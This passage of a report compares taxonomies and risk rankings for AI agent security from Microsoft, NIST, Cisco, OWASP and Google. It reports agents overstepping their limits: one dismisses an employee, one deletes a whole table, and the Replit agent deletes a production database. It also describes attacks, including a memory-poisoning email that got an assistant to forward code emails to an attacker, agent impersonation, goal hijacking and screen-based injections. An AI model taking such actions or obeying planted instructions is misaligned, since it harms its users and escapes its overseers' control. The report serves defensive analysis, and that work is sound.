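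The taxonomy divides its 27 failure modes in two ways. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. A failure is "novel" if it can happen only with agents, and "existing" if other AI systems have it too but agents make it more likely or more harmful.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, including agent impersonation | 4, including organisational knowledge loss |
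| Existing | 10, including memory poisoning | 7, including bias amplification |

The taxonomy extends well beyond ordinary security to include organisational knowledge loss. In its example, a company hands its financial records to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to prepare the accounts. No attacker is involved, and a CVE record would make no sense for this kind of failure.

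All six novel security failures concern systems in which several agents work together. In agent impersonation, for instance, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the fake receives work meant for the real one. Bryan and colleagues list the same six possible effects for each failure, from bad decisions to denial of service, so the categories differ in how the attacker gets in, not in their effects. Giving each agent a unique identity would help against impersonation, but it would help less against an attacker who has tampered with the process that creates new agents, because those agents would have genuine identities.

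Other boundaries are harder to justify. Bryan and colleagues file "excessive agency" under security, and their example is an agent that dismisses an underperforming employee after a manager asks it for advice. They file "misinterpretation of instructions" under safety. In that example, a user looking at a database record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Neither case involves an attacker, and narrower permissions would have prevented both.

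### The email assistant with a poisoned memory

The whitepaper includes a measured test of only one failure, memory poisoning. The team built an email assistant from open-source components and OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its user, and decided for itself what to remember. The attacker sent it one email with an instruction to forward later messages about the company's code to an outside address.

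The team then sent 30 harmless test emails, ten for each of the three responses. The ten that called for a reply were all about internal code. The assistant forwarded four of these to the attacker and replied to the other six without checking its memory. The team next added a standing instruction to check memory before replying, and the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

A developer might well make the same change to improve the product, since an assistant that forgets earlier conversations isn't much use. A vendor that tested for memory poisoning before the change would have badly underestimated the risk. The user would have had little warning, because the assistant still handled emails on other subjects correctly.

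Ten emails is a small sample, and four successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. Bryan and colleagues don't report how many emails the 80% figure is based on. The increase is still believable, because the team could see why the attack had failed and removed the cause. But the rates come from an assistant built for the experiment on a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a product such as Copilot.

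Bryan and colleagues suggest two defences, but report no test of either: an outside check before the assistant stores anything, and a check on each stored item before the assistant acts on it. The category is still a good one because it is easy to recognise, a tester can check for it with a single email, and neither defence is the obvious response to an ordinary prompt injection.

### Seven more categories after a year

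In June 2026 Microsoft published a second version of its taxonomy. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision. OpenClaw had suddenly become popular. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, had spread, with 99 CVE records for MCP-related software appearing in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products, and the red team had spent 12 months testing agents already in use.

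The table gives the seven new categories, along with any new defence in the announcement that clearly matches them.

| New category | What goes wrong | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | List every component, verify its origin and fix its version |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different final goal, without the attacker fully taking it over | None specific |
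| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and another agent believes it | Cryptographic proof of each agent's identity |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent | None specific |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a long task biases the agent's later decisions, though no single step looks wrong | Track where material came from and limit the influence of outside content |
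| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe tools or trust servers | Scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions and verify servers |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or memory design | None specific |

Session context contamination seems a useful addition. It resembles memory poisoning but lasts only for one session, so clearing the agent's long-term memory wouldn't help. A filter that judges each message separately would probably miss it. The category gives testers a reason to run a whole task from start to finish instead of testing only single prompts.

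Visual attacks are also distinct, because a text-only filter can't detect an instruction inside a picture. The announcement tells testers to look for such attacks but gives engineers no specific remedy.

The line between supply chain compromise and MCP abuse is less clear. If a developer installs a tool from a public registry whose description contains a hidden instruction, the finding fits both categories. Microsoft also offers much the same defences for both. Goal hijacking is hard to classify for a different reason. Testers would have to decide whether an agent that now works towards the attacker's goal has been "fully" compromised, and they could easily disagree.

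Microsoft also reports that, in its red team's tests, human approval steps were the safeguard that failed most consistently. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable entry point, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning so that one successful injection affected later sessions. Capability disclosure mattered more than it does for a simple chatbot, where leaked instructions mostly embarrass the vendor. Many of the most serious attacks on agents relied on details that the agent had revealed about itself.

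### What an outsider can check

The announcement doesn't give the number of engagements or products, or a success rate for any category. Microsoft says testers saw prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency", which could mean in eight engagements out of ten or in 60 out of 200. The phrase could also refer to attempts, in which case a single engagement might account for most of them.

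Even a correct count would partly reflect what the testers chose to do. If a team tries indirect injection on every agent but visual attacks only on the few that can see a screen, it can record more successful injections than visual attacks, even if visual attacks work more often when tried. To compare the two, a reader needs to know how many engagements included each attack.

Microsoft says the year's findings confirmed some of its predictions and "falsified others", but doesn't say which in its announcement. The falsified predictions would be among the most useful results. If the red team expected agent impersonation to be common, for example, but hardly ever saw it, other companies could spend less time on it. The announcement describes additions but no removals, so readers can't tell whether the evidence still supports every category from 2025.

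Outsiders can check some of Microsoft's account. Anyone can look up the CVE records for MCP software, and another laboratory could repeat the memory experiment because Bryan and colleagues name the model and describe the test emails. Gray Swan's competitions provide separate evidence that indirect injection works against many models. A company can test its own agents for each of the seven failures. Outsiders can therefore establish that these failures happen, but they have to rely on Microsoft for how often they happen.

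Protecting users can justify keeping an attack's details secret, but not withholding totals. A statement such as "Memory poisoning succeeded in 14 of the 20 engagements in which we tried it" would give an attacker almost no help and would let other red teams compare their results.

### How NIST classifies an attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) instead based NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They found more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024. Companies' findings reach the taxonomy mainly through published work. For example, it cites ATLAS on the altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal and presents the case as one of the few real poisoning attacks.

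Attacks are classified by the type of AI they target, when they occur, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The target may be predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot. The attack may occur while the developer is training the model or after its release.

Attackers have three possible goals for both types of system: to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), or to obtain private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for a crime.

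Access means what the attacker can control. An attacker with *query access* can send the model questions, and one with *training data control* can add or change examples that the model learns from. *Resource control* lets an attacker change documents or web pages that the model will read later, and *model control* lets them alter the model itself. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, *black-box* if they know little or nothing, and *gray-box* if they fall in between.

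The white-text email to the mailbox assistant is an attack on generative AI after its release. The attacker wants private information, has resource control, and may know nothing about the model. Microsoft's Azure exercise was a white-box attack on what seems to have been a predictive model. These descriptions help in choosing a defence, since keeping a model's details secret would hinder a white-box attack but not the email.

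Vassilev and colleagues list each type of attack under every goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection, for example, has one identifier, NISTAML.015, but appears under availability, integrity and privacy. An engineer worried about leaks can therefore find every relevant attack under privacy. Because many entries are repeats, counting them all overstates the number of distinct attacks.

The taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, as well as conventional attacks on the surrounding software, which are left to other taxonomies. It would therefore exclude both the invoice sent to the wrong Anna and the outdated copy of FFmpeg. This restriction makes the categories more consistent, but a red team that tests whole products will have many findings that don't fit any of them.

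### What the industry authors contributed

Six people wrote the 2025 edition. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson joined Cisco when it bought Robust Intelligence. Xander Davies and Maia Hamin came from the British and American government AI institutes. Only the first four wrote the previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), so half of that team came from industry.

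It's hard to say what the industry authors added, because the six say they contributed equally. Robust Intelligence describes the main change in the earlier edition as a new taxonomy for generative AI, with "abuse" as an additional attacker goal. The 2025 edition calls this goal "misuse". Cisco says the newer edition expanded the section on generative AI and added an index with a number for each attack. Neither company attributes particular passages to its own staff.

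In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), Vassilev writes that the index allows precise references to attacks and helps companies build products that check compliance. Cisco could benefit from this because it sells AI security, but so could its competitors. A university can also use the index's numbers to plan a course.

A comparison with Cisco's own summary suggests that the company's interest in selling detectors didn't determine what the taxonomy says about defences. Against direct prompt injection, Cisco recommends training the model and "deploying a real-time prompt injection detection solution for added security". Vassilev and colleagues include detectors in a much longer list of defences, but warn that attackers can fool them and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect. They also advise developers to design systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes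 produce malicious output.

### Cisco's own framework

Nine months after the NIST edition, Cisco published its own taxonomy. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the field. Neither Fordyce nor Anderson is a named author of the report.

The framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It covers harmful content as well as attacks on models, agents and their suppliers. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are types of content, such as profanity, hate speech and unauthorised legal advice. "Hallucinations / Misinformation" is one of them, although a model can invent facts without an attacker.

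Chang and colleagues compare their Cisco framework with the others on seven points, including content safety, supply chains and systems with several agents. They give their own framework "yes" on all seven. ATLAS and OWASP get one "yes" each, for AI security, and NIST gets one for covering the whole life of a system. NIST gets only "partial" for AI security, even though two Cisco employees helped write its taxonomy.

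Some of these grades are doubtful. Chang and colleagues grade ATLAS "no" for multiple agents and tools, but MITRE had added a group of agent techniques three months earlier, including one for the misuse of an agent's tools. Chang and colleagues also say that industry guidelines offer limited coverage of multi-agent systems. Their summary of Microsoft's work mentions its Responsible AI Standard and Counterfit but leaves out its April 2025 agent taxonomy, which lists six failures specific to multi-agent systems.

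They are right that the other schemes have gaps. NIST excludes accidents by design, and neither ATLAS nor NIST tries to list every kind of harmful content. A company that wants one checklist for both its security staff and its content moderators might reasonably prefer Cisco's. But the gaps are partly deliberate, because a narrower taxonomy is easier to maintain and to apply consistently.

Chang and colleagues also criticise AI laboratories for keeping their methods private, which makes independent checks difficult. The same objection applies to their own framework. They say they draw on attacks seen in real use and on their own research and red teaming, but their list of identifiers doesn't show which entries have such evidence.

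### One attack in three schemes

The attack on the email assistant shows how the schemes differ. A stranger's email delivers an instruction, the assistant stores it, and the assistant later forwards confidential messages.

| Part of the attack | Microsoft | NIST | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email delivers an instruction | Cross-domain prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
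| The assistant stores it | Memory poisoning | No separate entry in the index | Memory injection, or memory system corruption |
| The assistant forwards messages | Agent action abuse, listed as an effect | Privacy compromise, listed as a goal | Data exfiltration via agent tooling |

The schemes classify the attack's delivery the same way (though Microsoft uses its own name for it) but differ on the corrupted memory. Bryan and colleagues treat it as the main point of the attack. The NIST index would class the attack as another indirect prompt injection. Cisco has two suitable entries under different objectives, since an attacker may corrupt a memory either to keep a hold on the system ("persistence") or to damage it ("sabotage"). A tester who finds a planted instruction may not know which the attacker would have wanted.

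The word "poisoning" is also used inconsistently, so two engineers who both report "a poisoning attack" may mean different things. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as attacks during training, which doesn't fit the email assistant case because nobody retrained the assistant. But they also use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting false material in documents that a trained model consults, and class it as a form of indirect prompt injection. Chang and colleagues put knowledge base poisoning under "training data poisoning". Bryan and colleagues treat it as a separate failure mode from memory poisoning, though their test assistant kept its memories in a store very similar to a knowledge base.

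These differences affect the statistics. Suppose a red team has 30 findings in which outside text takes control of an agent, and in ten of them the instruction stays in memory. With NIST's index, the team would report 30 indirect prompt injections, without separating out the ten that are hardest to clean up. With Cisco's, it could report 30 injections and ten memory attacks, and a careless reader might add them to get 40. Both reports would be correct, but nobody could combine them without going back to the original findings.

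The label can also influence the repair. An engineer who reads "indirect prompt injection" will probably try to block the next malicious email, while one who reads "memory poisoning" is more likely to search for instructions the assistant has already stored. The email assistant needs both repairs, so a finding should probably carry both labels. ATLAS allows this because a case study can list several techniques in order.

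### Quick revisions and stable names

A company with findings in several schemes has to translate between them, and each new version adds work. Revisions also make trends hard to read. Suppose a team recorded 20 cases of "agent compromise" in 2025, then eight in 2026, along with 12 in a new category, "goal hijacking". The team has only divided the same kinds of failure differently, but it may look as if agents have become harder to compromise and a new danger has appeared.

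But slow revision also has drawbacks. Vassilev's slides describe the NIST taxonomy as "maintained annually", yet the editions they list are labelled 2023 and 2025. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on a page of the index, to be corrected in a future update. In the slides, Vassilev calls security research on agents "still in its early stages". Developers installing OpenClaw in January 2026 couldn't wait for that research to mature, but they could at least learn from Microsoft's April 2025 list that an agent's memory and tools were causes for concern.

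Much of the confusion comes from careless naming rather than speed. Bryan and colleagues don't number their categories, and they call the same failure "function compromise and malicious functions" in their overview and "tool compromise" in the detailed description. Chang and colleagues number theirs, but inconsistently. Objective OB-005 is "system manipulation" in the body of their report and "persistence" in the appendix, while OB-002 is "data theft" in one place and "jailbreak" in the other. A security team that stored only the numbers could misfile its findings without noticing.

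Chang and colleagues want to extend STIX, an established format for exchanging threat information, with fields based on their framework so that software could pass AI findings between companies automatically. This would be convenient, but it would also spread one vendor's categories, and any mistakes in their numbering, to people who had never compared them with the alternatives.

A red team is right to update its working list as soon as it finds something new, because its testers need a name for the problem. A shared taxonomy such as NIST's can wait until several organisations have seen the same failure. So that the taxonomy's maintainers can tell when that has happened, a company that revises its list should keep the old identifiers, show which categories it has split or merged, and say how many findings support each new one. Microsoft's announcement does none of this, so NIST couldn't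 tell from it whether the goal hijacking category is based on 50 engagements or two.

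## The OWASP lists: ranking risks by vote and by incident

OWASP's Top 10 lists help developers decide which risks to deal with first, whereas a taxonomy only sorts failures into categories. Volunteers choose the ten risks on each list and rank them. The Top 10 for LLM Applications treats a language model as one component of an application, such as a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that use tools, keep information from earlier sessions and trigger actions in other systems. Many products, including the mailbox assistant, fall under both.

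OWASP can't force anyone to follow its lists, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, observes that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the newest LLM list in its first 48 hours.

### From a proposal to a ranked entry

OWASP says it compiled the 2025 edition of its LLM list through brainstorming sessions, a vote, and feedback from people who secure LLM applications. Contributors propose risks and draft an entry for each, with an explanation, examples of attacks and suggested defences. Others comment on the drafts, practitioners vote on which risks matter most, and the project's leaders publish the result. According to Respan, the vote alone decided the order of the risks until 2026.

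Red-team findings can affect the vote even when companies keep them secret. For example, a tester who has broken into 20 email assistants can vote for prompt injection without naming any of them. The vote can therefore reflect evidence that no public catalogue contains, but nobody can check whether a particular voter has such evidence or has only read about the attack.

The limit of ten entries also affects the ranking. For the 2026 edition, the leaders put attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. They argued that narrow new categories would fragment the list. Two entries from 2023 were also merged into others. Model theft became part of "unbounded consumption", and insecure plugin design is now split between two other entries. A broad category tends to attract more votes and more incidents than a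 narrow one. If OWASP listed direct and indirect prompt injection separately, perhaps neither would rank first.

Entry numbers also change when OWASP merges or reranks risks. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A company that filed a finding under "LLM06" without a year may no longer be able to tell which risk it refers to.

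### The list for agents

OWASP published the agentic list in December 2025. Volunteers had already released a longer catalogue of threats to agents and a public draft of the Top 10. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Their contributor count may include people who only commented on the draft.

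| Entry | What goes wrong | Case that OWASP names |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text gives the agent a different goal | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses credentials or permissions beyond its task | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
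| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through others | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None |
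| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos et al., 2026) calls these ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but it names a case for only six. It illustrates the other four with scenarios that have no named victim. In one, a defensive agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down parts of the company's own network in response.

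The six named cases are also of different kinds. EchoLeak was a research finding with no reported victims. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Labels like MITRE's "demonstrated" and "realized" would let readers tell such cases apart.

### What the review board did

Besides the public comments, OWASP had an Expert Review Board of eleven people. Peter Bryan and Daniel Jones came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Apostol Vassilev came from NIST, Hyrum Anderson from Cisco, Matt Saner from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Egor Pushkin from Oracle and Michael Bargury from Zenity. The other two were Chris Hughes, a security author who runs the company Aquia, and Alejandro Saucedo, who advises the United Nations and the European Union. OWASP named the European Commission in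 its press release as one of the bodies represented, although Saucedo's advisory role is the only EU connection that Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention.

It is unclear whether the board could remove an entry, change the order or stop publication, or whether OWASP's volunteers could overrule it. In the press release, OWASP says the board "further evaluated" the list, while Sotiropoulos describes the board's role as "additional oversight". Microsoft says members of its red team helped review the list before publication and had an opportunity to "help shape" it.

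At least one name did change. The sixth entry is "Memory & Context Injection" on a slide that Sotiropoulos marks "Release Candidate", but "Memory & Context Poisoning" in the published list. The new name is closer to Microsoft's term, "memory poisoning", but that doesn't show that Bryan or Jones asked for it. OWASP hasn't published the board's objections or what the volunteers did about them, which could answer such questions. In its press release, five of the eleven reviewers endorsed the list, including Anderson, who called it "a thoroughly validated foundation".

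Some of the reviewers had also helped write the taxonomies that readers might use to check OWASP's list. Vassilev and Anderson co-wrote NIST's. Bryan led Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, which, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, refers to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats. He then reviewed OWASP's Top 10. Six months after the Top 10 was published, Microsoft added "goal hijacking" and "agentic supply chain compromise" to its own taxonomy, and both closely resemble OWASP entries. Microsoft's testers may have seen these failures independently, but the two groups have shared ideas, so agreement between their lists is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

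### Adding incidents to the vote

OWASP (2026) published its newest LLM list on 3 August 2026. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). For the first time, incident records affected the ranking.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explained the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a type of risk. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the records, and the remaining 14% or so lacked enough detail. In the final ranking, the vote counted for 75% and the incidents for 25%.

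The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the incident data to move an entry by "a tier" when it differed widely from the vote. Wilson said that in earlier years the project didn't have enough data to use.

| Risk | What it means | 2025 | 2026 |
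|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaves by an unauthorised route | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The application can do more than its task requires | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | An outside model, data set or other component is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts data that the model learns from or consults | 4 | 5 |
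| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up too much computing power or money | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | The model produces false output that looks credible | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Hidden instructions or details of tools leak out | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that picks material for the model has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

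Excessive agency rose three places because the vote and the incidents both supported a higher rank. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs he was sceptical of its high position, since an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own flaws. His argument is more an objection to limiting agency as a remedy than to the ranking, because an assistant that can delete a mailbox is dangerous even if another agent might later restore it.

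### Why the weights don't settle the order

Practitioners' votes and incident counts are in different units, so OWASP had to convert them to one scale before combining them. Respan, ReversingLabs and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all explain the new method and give the weights, but they don't describe this conversion, and neither does OWASP's press release.

The conversion can change the result. Suppose voters score each of four risks out of ten, and the project counts 5,000 incidents across those risks. The numbers in this table are invented.

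| Risk | Average vote | Incidents | Place using ranks | Place using ranges | Place using shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.0 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Information disclosure | 8.5 | 1,500 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | 8.0 | 900 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 5.0 | 2,500 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each method uses the same formula, where *V* is the converted vote and *I* is the converted number of incidents:

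score = 0.75 × *V* + 0.25 × *I*

When the scoring uses ranks, each risk's score is 0.75 times its rank in the vote plus 0.25 times its rank by incidents, and the risk with the lowest score is listed first. Prompt injection ranks first in the vote and fourth by incidents, so it scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. Disclosure ranks second on both and scores 2, which places it below prompt injection.

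Scaling each column by its range keeps more of the information. The highest value becomes 1, the lowest becomes 0, and the others fall in between. Prompt injection now gets 1 for votes and 0 for incidents, for a score of 0.75. Disclosure gets 0.875 and about 0.58, for a higher score of 0.80.

When each risk is scored by its share of the vote points and its share of the incidents, prompt injection has the lowest score of the four, 22.6%, with 29.5% of the points but only 2% of the incidents. The incidents spread the scores more than the vote does, despite having a third of its weight, because incident shares range from 2% to 50% and vote shares only from 16% to 30%.

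Prompt injection beats disclosure only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents, with both measured on the common scale. OWASP seems not to have averaged the places themselves, since that would probably have put disclosure first. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, so it was eleventh at best and would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure would have scored 2, a better result, if it came second on both measures, and Invicti describes it as an entry where they fully agree.

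OWASP therefore probably didn't average the rankings, or else its leaders adjusted the result. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 weighting decided every final position. If so, prompt injection must have had a big lead in the vote on whatever scale OWASP used. Citadelo writes that expert opinion kept prompt injection at the top, which could refer to the vote or to a decision after the count.

### OWASP's explanation for the missing exploits

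OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to good defences, and calls this the "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If OWASP is right, the low number of incidents is not a reason to relax those defences.

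The explanation is plausible, because a count of successful attacks doesn't show how many attacks were attempted. If defences stop 99% of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed. If they stop half of 200 attempts, 100 also succeed. Removing the defences would raise the number of successful attacks to 10,000 in the first case, but only to 200 in the second.

Red-team results support part of this explanation. Gray Swan's participants broke every model they attacked, and Microsoft's testers found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way into an agent. The danger is real for anyone a capable attacker targets. But these results also suggest that the models themselves don't stop determined attackers, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If defences do explain the low incident count, limits around the model probably account for much of the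 effect, such as letting an assistant read mail but not send it.

There are other possible explanations. Attackers may rarely use prompt injection because stolen passwords are easier to use. Victims may not notice an attack that leaves an ordinary-looking summary on the screen. Or the classifiers may have filed prompt injections under other risks.

EchoLeak shows how such misfiling could happen. Microsoft's record has "Information Disclosure" in its title, so a program that reads only that record could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure, which is the attack's effect, instead of prompt injection, which is its cause. If many records are misfiled this way, the project has undercounted prompt injection and overcounted disclosure. It could have reduced the problem by giving each record several labels, but no published account of its method mentions whether it did.

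Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Blocked attacks.** Vendors' logs would show how many prompt injections their defences stop. Millions of blocked attempts would support OWASP, while a few hundred would suggest that attackers prefer other methods.
- **Weakly defended products.** If defences keep the count low, products without them should suffer more successful attacks than similar products with them. Equal numbers would count against OWASP's explanation, provided that victims are equally likely to notice and report them.
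- **A second reading of the records.** Two people could take a few hundred records at random, read the original research behind each and label the cause. This would show how many prompt injections the classifiers had filed elsewhere, and it needs no private data.

Red teams can measure how much a product's defences help by running the same attacks with the defences on and off. These tests would not measure how many criminals attempt such attacks.

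OWASP should also apply its explanation, that good defences can keep a risk's incident count low, to the other entries. Anyone could use the same argument to keep a favourite risk on the list. Unless the project looks for evidence of this effect in every category, it can explain away the low counts that conflict with the vote and accept the rest.

### What a public database leaves out

Misinformation has the opposite problem. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranks near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list. The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, argues that security people think mainly about attackers, whereas a false answer can do harm without one. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a flaw in a company's code and files an urgent report, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The harm could be greater if the assistant had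 permission to change the code.

But OWASP's choice of sources may partly explain the gap. Vulnerability databases contain few cases of misinformation, because vendors rarely treat a false answer as a vulnerability. Most of the misinformation incidents presumably came from the database of AI harms, and most of the prompt injections from the vulnerability databases. If so, the relative counts of the two risks depend on how many records the project collected from each kind of database.

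Suppose a harm database has 2,000 records, half of them about misinformation, and a vulnerability database has 5,000, 4% of them about prompt injection. Misinformation leads by 1,000 records to 200. If the project had collected only 300 harm records, half of them still about misinformation, prompt injection would lead by 200 to 150, even though the risks themselves were the same.

OWASP's count of "incidents" also mixes actual and potential harm, because it includes records from vulnerability databases. Such a record shows that somebody found a flaw, but that person may have been a researcher, and attackers may never have used the flaw.

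*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a similar public collection with more than 7,000 entries, though nothing identifies it as the one OWASP used. It lists research demonstrations and published red-team findings as incidents, and it has one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's scanner. If NVIDIA's developers wrote ten new probes for prompt injection, the collection could gain ten prompt injection "incidents" without anyone attacking a product.

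Public databases also cover some products more fully than others. Anyone can inspect open-source software and report a flaw in it, while a vendor can fix a flaw that its own red team finds in a hosted service without reporting it publicly. A popular program that many researchers examine will produce more records than an obscure one with worse flaws. Companies that publish one-sentence descriptions may contribute more than their share of the 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort.

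Classifier errors matter most for the rarer risks. If 100 of the 6,639 sorted records belong to a category and the classifier wrongly adds 2% of the rest, the category gains about 131 false records and more than doubles in size. The published accounts of the method don't include an error rate.

These problems are a good reason to give the incidents less weight than the vote, as OWASP did, but they don't show that a quarter is the right amount. The vote has its own biases. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. A company that has never tested its assistant for prompt injection should probably follow the voters and start there. One that already limits what its assistant can do after a successful injection might gain more by checking the model's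 answers before other software acts on them.

Companies could make this choice more easily if they knew why each risk moved. Unbounded consumption climbed four places, the biggest rise on the list, but Mend.io attributes this to the vote, while Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes it to the incidents. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to set spending limits now, because if incidents caused the rise, others have already had the problem. A table of each risk's vote score, incident count and converted values would settle the disagreement and let readers recalculate the ranking with their own weights.

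## From findings to security guidance and tests

OWASP's list ranks prompt injection as the top risk, but engineers still have to decide what to build in response. Security guidance recommends *controls*, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as filtering incoming text or limiting what an assistant may do. Companies, volunteers, governments and standards bodies all publish such guidance, and their instructions for dealing with a malicious email differ a good deal.

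### Google's framework

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. SAIF now has a map of 15 AI risks, and Google Cloud says the map links each risk to controls. Google's *Controls* also states who can put each control in place: the company that made the model, the company that builds a product with it, or both. Six controls are relevant to the mailbox assistant. Google describes most of them in only one sentence, so the last column is an illustration.

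| Control | Listed under prompt injection? | What it could mean for the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation and sanitisation | Yes | A filter tries to block the email with white text |
| Output validation and sanitisation | Yes | Software removes the image address from the assistant's answer |
| Adversarial training and testing | Yes | The model learns from examples to ignore instructions in emails |
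| Agent permissions | No | The assistant can't open invoices when the user only asked about new mail |
| Agent user control | No | The user has to approve any message the assistant sends |
| Agent observability | No | A log shows that the assistant opened an invoice |

Google lists the last three under the harm an attack can cause, such as "rogue actions" and "sensitive data disclosure". This is logical, because permissions only limit what an injection achieves and don't stop it. But an engineer who looks up OWASP's top risk, "prompt injection", in Google's map will find the filters and the training, and could miss the controls that limit the damage.

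Red-team results suggest that some of this advice is weaker than the rest. Microsoft's testers found that human approval steps failed more consistently than any other safeguard, so agent user control needs other safeguards alongside it. Elsewhere in SAIF, Google advises developers to separate an agent's standing instructions from user data and other inputs, "often using special control tokens". HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw worked by imitating such tokens in a web page, so developers who follow Google's advice also have to make sure that outside text can't contain them.

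Google wrote SAIF, and following it is voluntary. In September 2025, Google gave the SAIF risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). More than 45 organisations now belong to CoSAI, which says anyone can contribute to its technical work without paying to be a sponsor.

CoSAI has since made the controls more detailed. For example, an agent acting for someone else should check that the caller is allowed to do what they ask, rather than rely on its own, often broader, permissions. CoSAI has also linked controls to ATLAS, OWASP's list and other schemes, though it calls these links a "best-effort initial population". One version of the map links agent permissions to OWASP's LLM06, which fits the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. In the 2026 list, LLM06 covers runaway costs, so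 a reader looking up that problem would be directed to a control on permissions.

### OWASP's advice for testers and builders

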